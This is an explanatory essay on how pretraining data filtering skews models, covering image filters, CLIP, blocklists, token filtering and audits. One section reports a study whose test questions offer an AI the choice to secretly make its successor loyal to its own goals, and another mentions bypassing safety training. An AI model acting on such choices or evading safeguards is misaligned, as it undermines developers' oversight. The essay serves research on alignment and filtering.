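Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) said that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

The filter probably also prevented harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of sexual images made without people's consent, counts the search results for "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" that were linked to each generation of Stable Diffusion. There were at least 179,345 for version 1 and 300,000 for the later XL version, but only 128 for version 2. Changes in the models' design and users' preferences may explain part of the difference, according to the study.

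Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared three versions directly in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*. They tested safety with prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, and gender bias with 50 pictures for each of ten occupations.

| Version | Adult-content filter | Unsafe pictures | Average share of the more common gender | Men among "CEO" pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 20.9% | 91.7% | 98.0% |
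| 2.1 | Yes | 14.4% | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| XL | Not disclosed | 11.3% | 99.0% | 100% |

After Stability AI added the filter, pictures of occupations became more dominated by one gender on average. The share of men among cooks, for example, rose from 55% to 72%. But for "CEO", the prompt in OpenAI's example, the filtered version produced slightly more women. In a separate test of personal descriptions such as "emotional person", the average imbalance also fell between versions 1.5 and 2.1.

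These results neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 differ in the part of the model that processes prompts as well as in their training data, so the filter may not have caused any of the changes in gender.

### A filter that matches pictures with captions

Version 1.5's training data, which Wu and colleagues describe as unfiltered, was unfiltered only for adult content. The data came from LAION, whose builders had already used CLIP to discard most of the picture-caption pairs they had collected. The filter turns each picture and its caption into lists of numbers and removes the pair if the similarity between the lists falls below a threshold. It is meant to remove captions that don't describe their pictures.

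In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to score 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the raw collection of DataComp, an academic benchmark, and kept the highest-scoring 30%. Pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" were less likely to pass than those with other identity words, even though CLIP is not a toxicity classifier.

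The researchers used Amazon's face-analysis software to label gender in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% after, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%. The ratio of men to women rose by 15%, compared with the 9% implied by OpenAI's caption counts. A filter unrelated to sex or violence can therefore skew the gender balance at least as much as one that targets them.

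Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that filtering removes a larger fraction of the data about groups that were already scarce in it. They found the same tendency for languages. English captions were the most common and passed the filter most often, at 48%, followed by captions in other Western languages such as Spanish and Dutch. Websites with non-Western country domains also tended to have low pass rates. This is partly because CLIP learned from English captions, but some of the gap between Western and non-Western countries remained when the researchers looked only at English text.

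The pattern did not hold for every group. When the researchers sorted faces by race, pictures classed as white were the most common but had the second-lowest pass rate, above only those classed as Asian. Pictures classed as Black had the highest pass rate. These labels are uncertain because they were assigned using CLIP itself.

After filtering, the women pictured also tended to be younger, and captions tied each gender more closely to stereotyped words. Pictures of young people passed more often if they were labelled female, while pictures of people over 20 passed more often if they were labelled male. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" were more likely to pass if they also contained words for women, and those containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also contained words for men.

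These differences are in the data, and Hong and colleagues did not train models to see whether the generated pictures also changed. They also did not establish that CLIP scores otherwise identical image-caption pairs differently because of the people in them. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, in which case even an unbiased filter that checks whether captions match images would keep a larger share of those groups' images.

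## What happens when a filter removes nearly everything about one subject?

Toxicity and quality filters remove some of the text about many subjects at once, which makes their effect on any one subject hard to trace. A few research teams have chosen a single subject, removed as much text about it as they could, and trained a model on the rest. The best-documented experiments removed text about AI itself and about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The results show what a model does with a subject that its training data barely covers, although neither subject is a rarely mentioned person or group.

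### Removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and warnings about dangerous AI make language models behave worse. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, with and without a blocklist aimed at discussion of AI.

Some terms on the list were enough on their own to remove a document. These included the names of AI companies, the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, and technical terms such as "large language models". Other terms, such as "AI" and "robot", triggered the filter only if the document also contained a word from another list, such as "kills", "manipulates" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the data for the main part of pretraining and 7.9% for a shorter final stage. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeated copies of other documents.

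The researchers designed the list to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled sample that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and they accepted many false positives to do so. The list includes the word "transformer" because it names a type of neural network, so the filter probably removed pages about electrical transformers. It also caught a podcast transcript, partly an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest mentioned "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species.

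A cheerful review of a robot vacuum cleaner could pass the filter if it contained none of the negative words. So the filter reduced the amount of text about AI and removed a larger share of the negative mentions than of the neutral ones.

The team tested the models with 4,174 questions that each put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning that it goes against what the people in charge want. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

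The researchers also trained models with extra documents, written by language models, that made up about 1% of the training data. In one set, AIs chose the misaligned action in situations like those in the article questions, and in another they chose the acceptable one. Each set had around 2,800 documents per article question and none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

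| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4.2% | 4.0% |

### What the filtered model still expected of an AI

Filtering moved the model's answers from 45% to 31%, further from the 50% expected from guessing. If the filter had only left the model with no associations with AI, its answers should have moved towards 50%. The filtered model still associated AI with particular behaviour, and with better behaviour than the unfiltered model did.

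Those expectations could have come from the neutral pages that remained or from text about how decent people behave. The wording of the questions may also have helped, because the acceptable action is usually easy to recognise. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

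Part of the improvement may come from the test format. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50%. If a share $b$ of a model's answers depend only on position and it picks the misaligned action at rate $m$ in the rest, its measured rate is

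$$0.5\,b + (1-b)\,m$$

With most of the prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A rate of 60% means $b$ is about 0.2. If $m$ were the filtered model's 30.9%, the measured rate would then be 34.7%, so a bias of that size would explain about 4 of the 14 points between the two models.

The filtered model looked worse on a personality test. Each question had four answers, two showing a high level of a trait and two a low level, so guessing would again give 50%. The filtered model was closer to guessing than the others on ordinary traits such as agreeableness. It also scored higher than the unfiltered model on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it hadn't properly learned how an AI should behave. The blocklist removed any page that named OpenAI or mentioned large language models, so it may have removed many portrayals of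 polite assistants as well as those of killer robots. Post-training erased most of the personality differences.

### Adding text compared with removing it

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to unfiltered data cut misaligned answers to the article questions from 45% to 9%, much more than the filter did, even though all the negative text remained. For the textbook questions, which had no documents of their own, the added text lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the filter lowered it to 22%. Using both methods gave a slightly lower rate than adding documents alone.

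The comparison between adding and removing documents is uneven, because the blocklist was broad and crude, while the added documents described the same situations as the article questions. Results on the textbook questions show that the models had learned more than answers to particular questions, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks.

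The team also tried a less targeted approach, adding more than 5,000 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories made up 1 to 2% of the final stage of pretraining, and models trained on them gave far more misaligned answers than models trained on the documents about specific dilemmas. Friendly portrayals of AI in general may therefore do little to change a particular expectation about it. Even the documents about dilemmas barely changed the models' scores on ordinary personality traits.

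Timing also mattered. When the team spread documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training, the misaligned rate on article questions rose by only six percentage points. The rate reached 73.5% when the team put one-tenth as many tokens of these documents into a short extra stage at the end.

### After post-training

The team then gave all the models the same post-training. The table shows the finished assistants' results on the article questions under two different instructions.

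| Training data | Base model | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AIs | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AIs | 4.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

The filter's advantage fell from 14 points to 10 or 6, depending on the instruction, and was only 4 points when the assistants got no description of themselves. The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour gave fewer misaligned answers than the filtered model. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that some text from 4chan made a model easier to detoxify later. But the extra examples had this effect only when they were present throughout pretraining. When the team added them only in the final stage, the finished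 assistant still chose the misaligned action 42% of the time with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" instruction.

The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written actions is also much simpler than acting in the world. The results are for filtering with a word list, and a good classifier might have changed the mix of training data more cleanly and given a different result.

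### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used models of the same size and design to test whether filtering could keep out biological knowledge related to weapons. The first stage of their filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from research papers. In the second stage, a classifier could review the flagged documents and let some through.

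The team tested the models on questions about the unwanted biology in two formats. The first was multiple choice with four answers. The second was harder because it scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Guessing would give 25% in either format. The last column shows scores on a broad test of school and university subjects.

| Filter | Removed, main stage | Removed, final stage | Four choices shown | Choices not shown | General knowledge |
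|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list throughout | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, with classifier review in the final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did somewhat better than guessing when they could see all the choices, perhaps because they could rule out answers that looked wrong. Unlike the AI experiment, this one produced something close to plain ignorance. A model can't use general ideas about how the world works to figure out which mutation made a virus more infectious.

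O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not against what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact. To test this idea, they examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was more likely than the other model to comply when the prompt included examples of compliance. Both models were small, so this is only modest support for the idea.

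### What disappears along with the subject

Most of what the biology word list removed was probably harmless. In a test set of about 30,000 documents, the list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Research papers made up a far larger share of that test set than of the web, so a milder version of the filter gives a better indication. In that version, the classifier scored every document the list had flagged, and only those scoring above 0.5 were removed. This removed 0.94% of the main pretraining documents instead of 8.4%, which means the classifier rated almost nine in ten of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than not.

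Classifier review did not solve the problem at 0.0105, the much lower threshold the team mainly used. Documents that failed both stages included a news story about oil prices that mentioned a new coronavirus variant, and a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. A tournament like that may have only a handful of pages about it, so a filter for dangerous biology can remove much of the text about something unrelated to biology just because of the year it was in the news.

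The general-knowledge score fell by 1.7 points with the word list alone and hardly at all with classifier review in the final stage. In the blog post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI team said it was surprised by how little the filter had hurt performance, and concluded that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". That conclusion is fair for average ability, but the tests ask about common subjects and everyday situations, so they could not detect the loss of one basketball tournament, or of a thousand similar things.

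Anthropic's researchers found that filtering out weapons knowledge first weakened the harmless knowledge closest to it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without the company's filter. At the threshold the researchers chose, accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. Filtering too aggressively mainly weakened ordinary chemistry and biology, much as Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter weakened answers about biology.

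The same experiments show that it is hard to predict a filter's effect by testing its classifier. Of the classifiers, a large model following written instructions scored best on Chen and colleagues' test documents. But adding it as a second check made the filter fail, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. The team suspects that its test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages.

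Later work has tried more precise methods. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" and describes a method developed with the research company AE Studio. The method confines what a model learns from, say, virology texts to a separate set of artificial neurons, which the developer can delete after training. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deletion worked about as well as filtering. The researchers warn that some knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either method to separate.

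### Can a model get the missing knowledge back?

A model can use information missing from its training data if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

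This is a problem for keeping dangerous knowledge away from people who can search for it, but it helps with harmless subjects such as a minor poet. Even if a filter had removed every page about the poet from its training data, an assistant with web search could find the poet's biography and answer questions about it. The assistant would have to search for and find the right text, however, which the experiment supplied every time. The experiment also tested only facts, so it doesn't show whether a page in the prompt would change a model's attitude to a group.

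Restoring removed knowledge through further training can be hard. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of research papers on the removed subject, and the models still answered questions about it less well than the original unfiltered model. Far less text than that exists about any village or small religious community. However, Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The results may differ because a model can quickly learn to predict a field's style and vocabulary without learning enough to answer questions about it.

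### Do the results apply to people and social groups?

The AI experiment is unusually direct evidence for the mechanism behind skewed associations. Its filter kept neutral mentions of AI more often than negative ones, and the resulting model predicted better behaviour from an AI, as the retention formula would suggest. A filter that kept hostile mentions of a community more often than ordinary ones could plausibly lead a model to predict worse behaviour from its members. But Tice and colleagues changed both the amount of text and the mix, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

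AI is also a far more common subject than those most at risk from filtering. Even after the blocklist, the corpus may have contained more pages about robots and computers than the unfiltered web contains about many small communities. In addition, each model in the test had to play the AI in the question, which is different from describing other people. Text about AI may have a special influence on how a model plays an AI assistant.

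One side experiment comes closer to the case of a rare entity. The team invented an entity, identified only by a special symbol, and added 28,872 stories in which it behaved virtuously. When told that it was this entity, the model chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did when playing an AI. So a model may be able to form expectations about a name that appears only in a limited set of stories. However, this model's training data had also been through the AI filter, which lowers the misaligned rate by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the difference.

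The two subjects suggest that removing text would affect a model's facts and attitudes differently. A model trained on almost no pages about a small religious community would probably lack basic facts, such as when its festivals are and who founded it, just as the filtered biology models lacked facts about viruses. It could still associate certain traits with the community's members, based on the few pages left or on text about other religions. O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities is consistent with this, though they did not apply it to social groups. This would be bad for the community, because the model would have lost the details that could contradict a stereotype but might still have the stereotype.

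The success of adding documents about AI behavior is harder to repeat for a subject like a religious community. Developers can decide how they want an AI to behave and then generate millions of documents in which it does. They can't decide what a religious community is like, and inventing a flattering picture of it would be another distortion. Real writing by and about the community would avoid that problem, but there may not be much of it to add if the community is rarely mentioned.

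## How can the skew be measured and reduced?

A developer who has both the unfiltered and the filtered corpus can measure a filter's skew without training a model. The retention formula requires only counts of how often an entity is mentioned in each context before and after filtering.

### Auditing a filter

An audit for one entity could go as follows:

1. List the names people use for the entity, and discard matches that mean something else.
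2. Count the mentions before and after filtering, and record which filter removed each one.
3. Sort the mentions into contexts such as news, daily life, pornography and abuse.
4. Calculate the retention rate for each context.
5. Read random samples of what the filter removed and what it kept.

Software can help with the first and third steps. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched Common Crawl for 97 words that can describe people, such as "Asian" and "blind". They trained one classifier to discard uses that don't describe people, such as "Asian cuisine", and another to judge whether a sentence portrays the group positively, neutrally or negatively.

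The audit should sort mentions with a different classifier from the one used for filtering, because the filtering classifier would label every harmless page it wrongly removed as abuse.

The rates for a rare entity will be rough, but with so few mentions the auditor can read them all.

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote hateful sentences and used a language model to estimate how likely each one was to follow the start of each document. They proposed removing documents where a hateful sentence was a likely continuation. Eleven of the team's colleagues then labelled samples of both the text proposed for removal and the text to be kept. They found that 83% of the text proposed for removal was harmless, but that harmful documents were 14 times as common there as in the text to be kept.

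With both samples, we can estimate retention rates. The table assumes the filter removes the top-scoring tenth of documents, which seems to be what the paper's samples represent. The table leaves out documents the readers couldn't classify.

| Kind of document | Removed, per 10,000 documents | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 94 | 59 | 39% |
| Explains or opposes hateful views | 59 | 72 | 55% |
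| Other harmless text | 832 | 8,339 | 91% |

On these figures, the filter removes almost half of the writing that explains or opposes racism and similar views. A group mentioned online mainly in histories of its persecution would lose much of its coverage, even though the ratio of harmful to explanatory text would improve. The team's final threshold removed only 3.7% of the data, so the actual losses were smaller.

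Ngo and colleagues also used a blocklist, but they first edited it so that words such as "asian" and "canadian" would not trigger it. Any developer can make the same correction with almost no effort.

Even careful readers will disagree about some samples. The two students who read flagged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues cited racial objectification as a reason to remove 32 sentences and the representation of a group as a reason to keep 37. An audit is more useful if it records these reasons along with the decisions.

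### Who can run an audit

A corpus of several terabytes is hard to search with ordinary tools. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents software that counts and searches the contents of ten open corpora, including C4 and the Pile. Users can retrieve every document that contains a name or a combination of terms. For example, searching for a village's name with "wedding", and then with "flood", would give a rough count of the documents that mention the village in each context. The software can also count positive and negative language around demographic terms. It ran on one large server and a search cluster, which many universities could afford.

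Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in two of the corpora were duplicates, so an auditor should count distinct pages as well as mentions. A search covers only the text still in a corpus, so an auditor also needs the removed text to calculate retention rates. C4's makers released a version without the word-list filter, but most developers release nothing comparable.

Outsiders can't do any of this for closed models, because their developers publish too little about the corpus or the filters. *Dolma* (2024) reviews what developers had published about their data, and its entry for Claude reads "we know next to nothing about the pretraining data used for Claude".

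A developer could still publish retention rates without releasing its corpus. Stranisci and colleagues similarly propose that developers document how often a word list flags text about different groups. Such figures could reveal a skew only if they covered all the text about a group, broken down by context.

### What the remedies do, and what researchers have tested

The table compares six ways to reduce the damage from filtering.

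| Remedy | What happens to the text | Main cost | What researchers tested in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter single tokens | The flagged tokens go and the rest of the page stays | Running a classifier on the whole corpus | Medical knowledge, general ability, refusals |
| Label text | Everything stays, with markers for good or bad text | Running a classifier on the whole corpus | Toxicity, leaks of personal data, code style, general ability |
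| Filter lightly and correct later | Nearly everything stays | Safety training, and a riskier base model | Toxicity, truthfulness, tone towards groups |
| Choose which near-duplicates to keep | Pictures of scarce groups get priority | About an hour of extra processing | Gaps between groups, associations in image search |
| Limit negative text about each group | Most negative sentences go | Running two classifiers on the corpus | Nothing (only associations in the data) |
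| Consult the people described | Depends on their advice | People's time | Nothing |

Two other remedies are to give some pictures extra weight, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, and to add documents about well-behaved AIs, as Tice and colleagues did.

### Filtering tokens instead of pages

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects.

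Their classifier estimates whether each token on a page is medical. It uses the text on both sides of the token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers then tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

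Token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on subjects further from medicine.

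Token filtering could be very useful for entities that pages mention only in passing. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter deleted an article about a basketball tournament because it mentioned that the pandemic had cancelled the event. A token filter could hide the few words about the virus and keep the names of the teams, players and host town. This is an inference, since Rathi and Radford didn't check what happened to the names on partly filtered pages.

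Some names would probably still disappear. The researchers spread the medical label to neighbouring tokens that showed any sign of being medical, so that the classifier caught whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". The risk would be greater for an entity that shares its name with a disease, as the town of Norwalk in Ohio does with the Norwalk virus.

Token filtering also suits medical text better than hostile text, because medical writing has its own vocabulary. A polite claim that an ethnic group is dishonest may contain no word that a filter could sensibly hide. If a filter hid only the slurs in abusive text, the model would still learn from the contemptuous text around them.

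Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model. The larger model learns the wanted subjects from the text that is left. But if a subject has only ten pages, the filter may remove all of them, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep the unwanted text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put one of two markers in front of every sentence in the training data, depending on whether a toxicity classifier rated the sentence acceptable. The trained model then generated text starting from the marker for acceptable sentences.

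The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters. Markers lowered the average toxicity score of a model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of general ability. Filtering was best or second best at reducing unwanted output in all three of the paper's tasks, but it clearly reduced general ability in the tasks on personal data and code style.

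*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of label on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. MEDA adds a toxicity score before a passage, such as "toxicity: 0.1". INST adds a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." The researchers labelled only passages with high or low toxicity scores, so with INST about two thirds of the data was unchanged.

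When prompts began with the non-toxic instruction, INST reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries by 61%. Replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones reduced it by 17%. Most of INST's advantage depended on the instruction being in the prompt. Both kinds of label also slightly improved the models' ability to recognise offensive text, which strict filtering tends to weaken.

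Those recognition tests, which the paper calls "bias detection", don't measure the model's own associations. The paper's only evidence about portrayal is one example, in which the models were given the start of a sentence about a claim concerning African Americans. The ordinary model wrote that they are lazy, while the INST model wrote about equal treatment in voting.

Labelling helps with rare entities because the model trains on every mention, but it may not remove the skew from the model's output. In the earlier invented example, a toxicity classifier removed 40% of a community's ordinary mentions and only 10% of the polite hostility. If it labelled those mentions "bad" instead, the text labelled "good" would have the same mix as the filtered corpus. A model that learned the labels perfectly would reproduce that mix whenever it started from the "good" marker. It would have learned more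 about the community, but the biased classifier would still determine how it wrote about the community by default.

Some later work has used the method. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 with markers on only a fraction of the training data. Li and colleagues included MEDA and INST among the methods they compared in experiments with 4chan text. Labeling the data takes little compute, since the classifier can be much smaller than the model being trained.

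### Filtering lightly and correcting later

Meta chose not to filter toxic text when it trained Llama 2, a family of models that anyone can download. The company's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), explains that unfiltered data would make the models more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, reduce the number of examples needed for safety training, and avoid "the accidental demographic erasure sometimes caused by over-scrubbing". Meta did exclude some websites that held a lot of personal information.

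Meta counted some demographic terms in the unfiltered corpus. Among documents containing any third-person pronoun for people, 51% contained a form of "he" and 28% a form of "she". Among documents containing any of the listed religious terms, 33% contained "christian" and 13% "jewish". Meta did not compare these counts with a filtered version, so the paper explains the company's concern about erasure but does not measure how much erasure the company avoided.

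The choice may have made the base models more toxic. On a test of toxic writing about different groups, 21% to 26% of their output was toxic, about the same as for the first Llama models and most of the competitors Meta tested. *Llama 2* suggests that the lack of filtering may explain why the models did no better, and warns developers not to release products built on the base models without further safety training. The paper also reports that less filtered models needed fewer safety examples, but gives no figures for this. Li and colleagues later found that training on some toxic text made a model easier to detoxify, which supports this claim.

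It is unclear how far other developers followed Meta. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that interest in filtering fell as developers turned to post-training, and that Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 without removing it. But Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories filter some data for safety, and cite the Llama 3 report as an example. Both descriptions could be right if Meta removed some kinds of material and only labelled others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mention filtering in their recent documents, so Meta's approach to Llama 2 has not become standard.

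### The case for strict filtering

Correcting a model after pretraining is risky if the correction doesn't last. Rathi and Radford argue that developers can hardly remove a capability once a base model has it. Users can get around safety training with carefully chosen prompts, and anyone who can download a model can train away its safeguards.

One study compared data filtering with an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of medicine. It then retrained its largest models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing the unlearning, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. The advantage of filtering also grew with model size.

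A developer who filters too much can train the model on the missing material later. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and training a copy of it on the removed text to make a fully capable version for trusted users. They also answer the objection that a filtered model is harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, models pretrained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model pretrained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

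This is a good argument for filtering out instructions for making weapons, but it is weaker for text about people. A developer has to notice that a small community is missing before restoring it, and *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that continued training taught models almost nothing about rare entities. A virology filter also doesn't need to remove a community's everyday writing, so a developer can filter virology strictly and everyday writing leniently.

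Developers can also act early without deleting text. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the markers throughout pretraining produced less toxic text than models given them only in the last half or tenth. Leaving the text in doesn't have to damage a model's general ability either, since Mohri and colleagues found that large models can learn well from unfiltered data if they get enough training.

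### Rebalancing what remains

Removing duplicates can also skew a collection, and researchers have tested a correction for this on trained models. *FairDeDup*, by Slyman, Lee and colleagues, modifies an existing method that finds groups of similar pictures and keeps one from each. The pictures don't have to be copies, so two photographs of different doctors can count as duplicates. FairDeDup uses a list of 110 descriptions combining age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and from each group it keeps the picture that best matches whichever description is rarest among the pictures kept so far.

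The team trained three models to match pictures with text, one on the full collection and one on the half chosen by each method. Training on half the data barely changed ordinary accuracy. The first three rows of the table show differences in how well a model recognises people's occupations. The other rows show how unevenly groups appear in the top 1,000 results for searches such as "a photo of a smart person". A value of zero would mean no difference or unevenness.

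| Measure | Full collection | Ordinary method | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap for any occupation | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Largest skin-tone gap for any occupation | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Average gap between middle-aged and young people | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Gender unevenness in searches | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Racial unevenness in searches | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
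| Age unevenness in searches | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

FairDeDup removed almost all of the extra gender skew in searches and brought racial skew below its level with the full collection, but some of the results for age got worse. The searches test associations directly, because they show which groups a model links with words like "smart". However, the experiment tested the removal of duplicates, not a toxicity or quality filter, and the models match pictures with text instead of generating them.

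The method works only for groups on the list. A developer could add a village or a small religious community, but the model that compares pictures with descriptions would have to recognise it. Slyman and colleagues warn that their method inherits that model's biases, and a model trained on few pictures of a community may not recognise it.

For text, Udagawa and colleagues tried limiting negative sentences to 1% of the sentences about each group. In their data, more than 20% of sentences about white people were negative, the highest share for any racial or ethnic group. Reducing a 20% share to 1% would mean keeping only about 4% of the negative sentences. The share of sentences about white people that contained "supremacist" fell to 19% of its original level, and the share of sentences about Arabs that contained "terrorist" fell to 46% of its original level. Associations with words such as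 "hospitality" stayed the same or rose slightly.

The cap could also do harm. The words most associated with negative sentences about Black people included "breathe", "shot", "cops" and "falsely", which suggests that many of the sentences came from news about police violence. Deleting those sentences would remove this news along with insults against Black people. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the rebalanced data, because of the cost, so its effect on a model's associations is unknown.

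### Consulting the people described

Members of a group may be better than a developer at distinguishing insults from jokes, or reports of abuse from abuse. Stranisci and colleagues recommend asking affected groups how training data should represent them, then testing filters on material those groups help choose. They also recommend following data sovereignty principles, which give communities a say in how data about them is collected and who owns it. A community might then withdraw its writing, which would leave the model with even less text by its members.

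Developers have tried little of this. The makers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, held events where communities of language researchers chose websites for the corpus. That gave more people influence over the sources, but the participants weren't necessarily members of the groups the text described. In studies by Dorn, Deas and their colleagues, gender-queer annotators and speakers of African American English judged texts. The researchers used those judgments to help evaluate existing classifiers and corpora, but not to build a new filter and train a model on the result.

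Consultation would be hardest for the rarest entities. A large religious organisation can send representatives to meet a developer, but a minor poet may have no one to represent them, and no developer could consult every village. For such entities, a developer could at least run the audit automatically on a random sample of rare names, and have people read the pages whenever a filter removed most of an entity's mentions.
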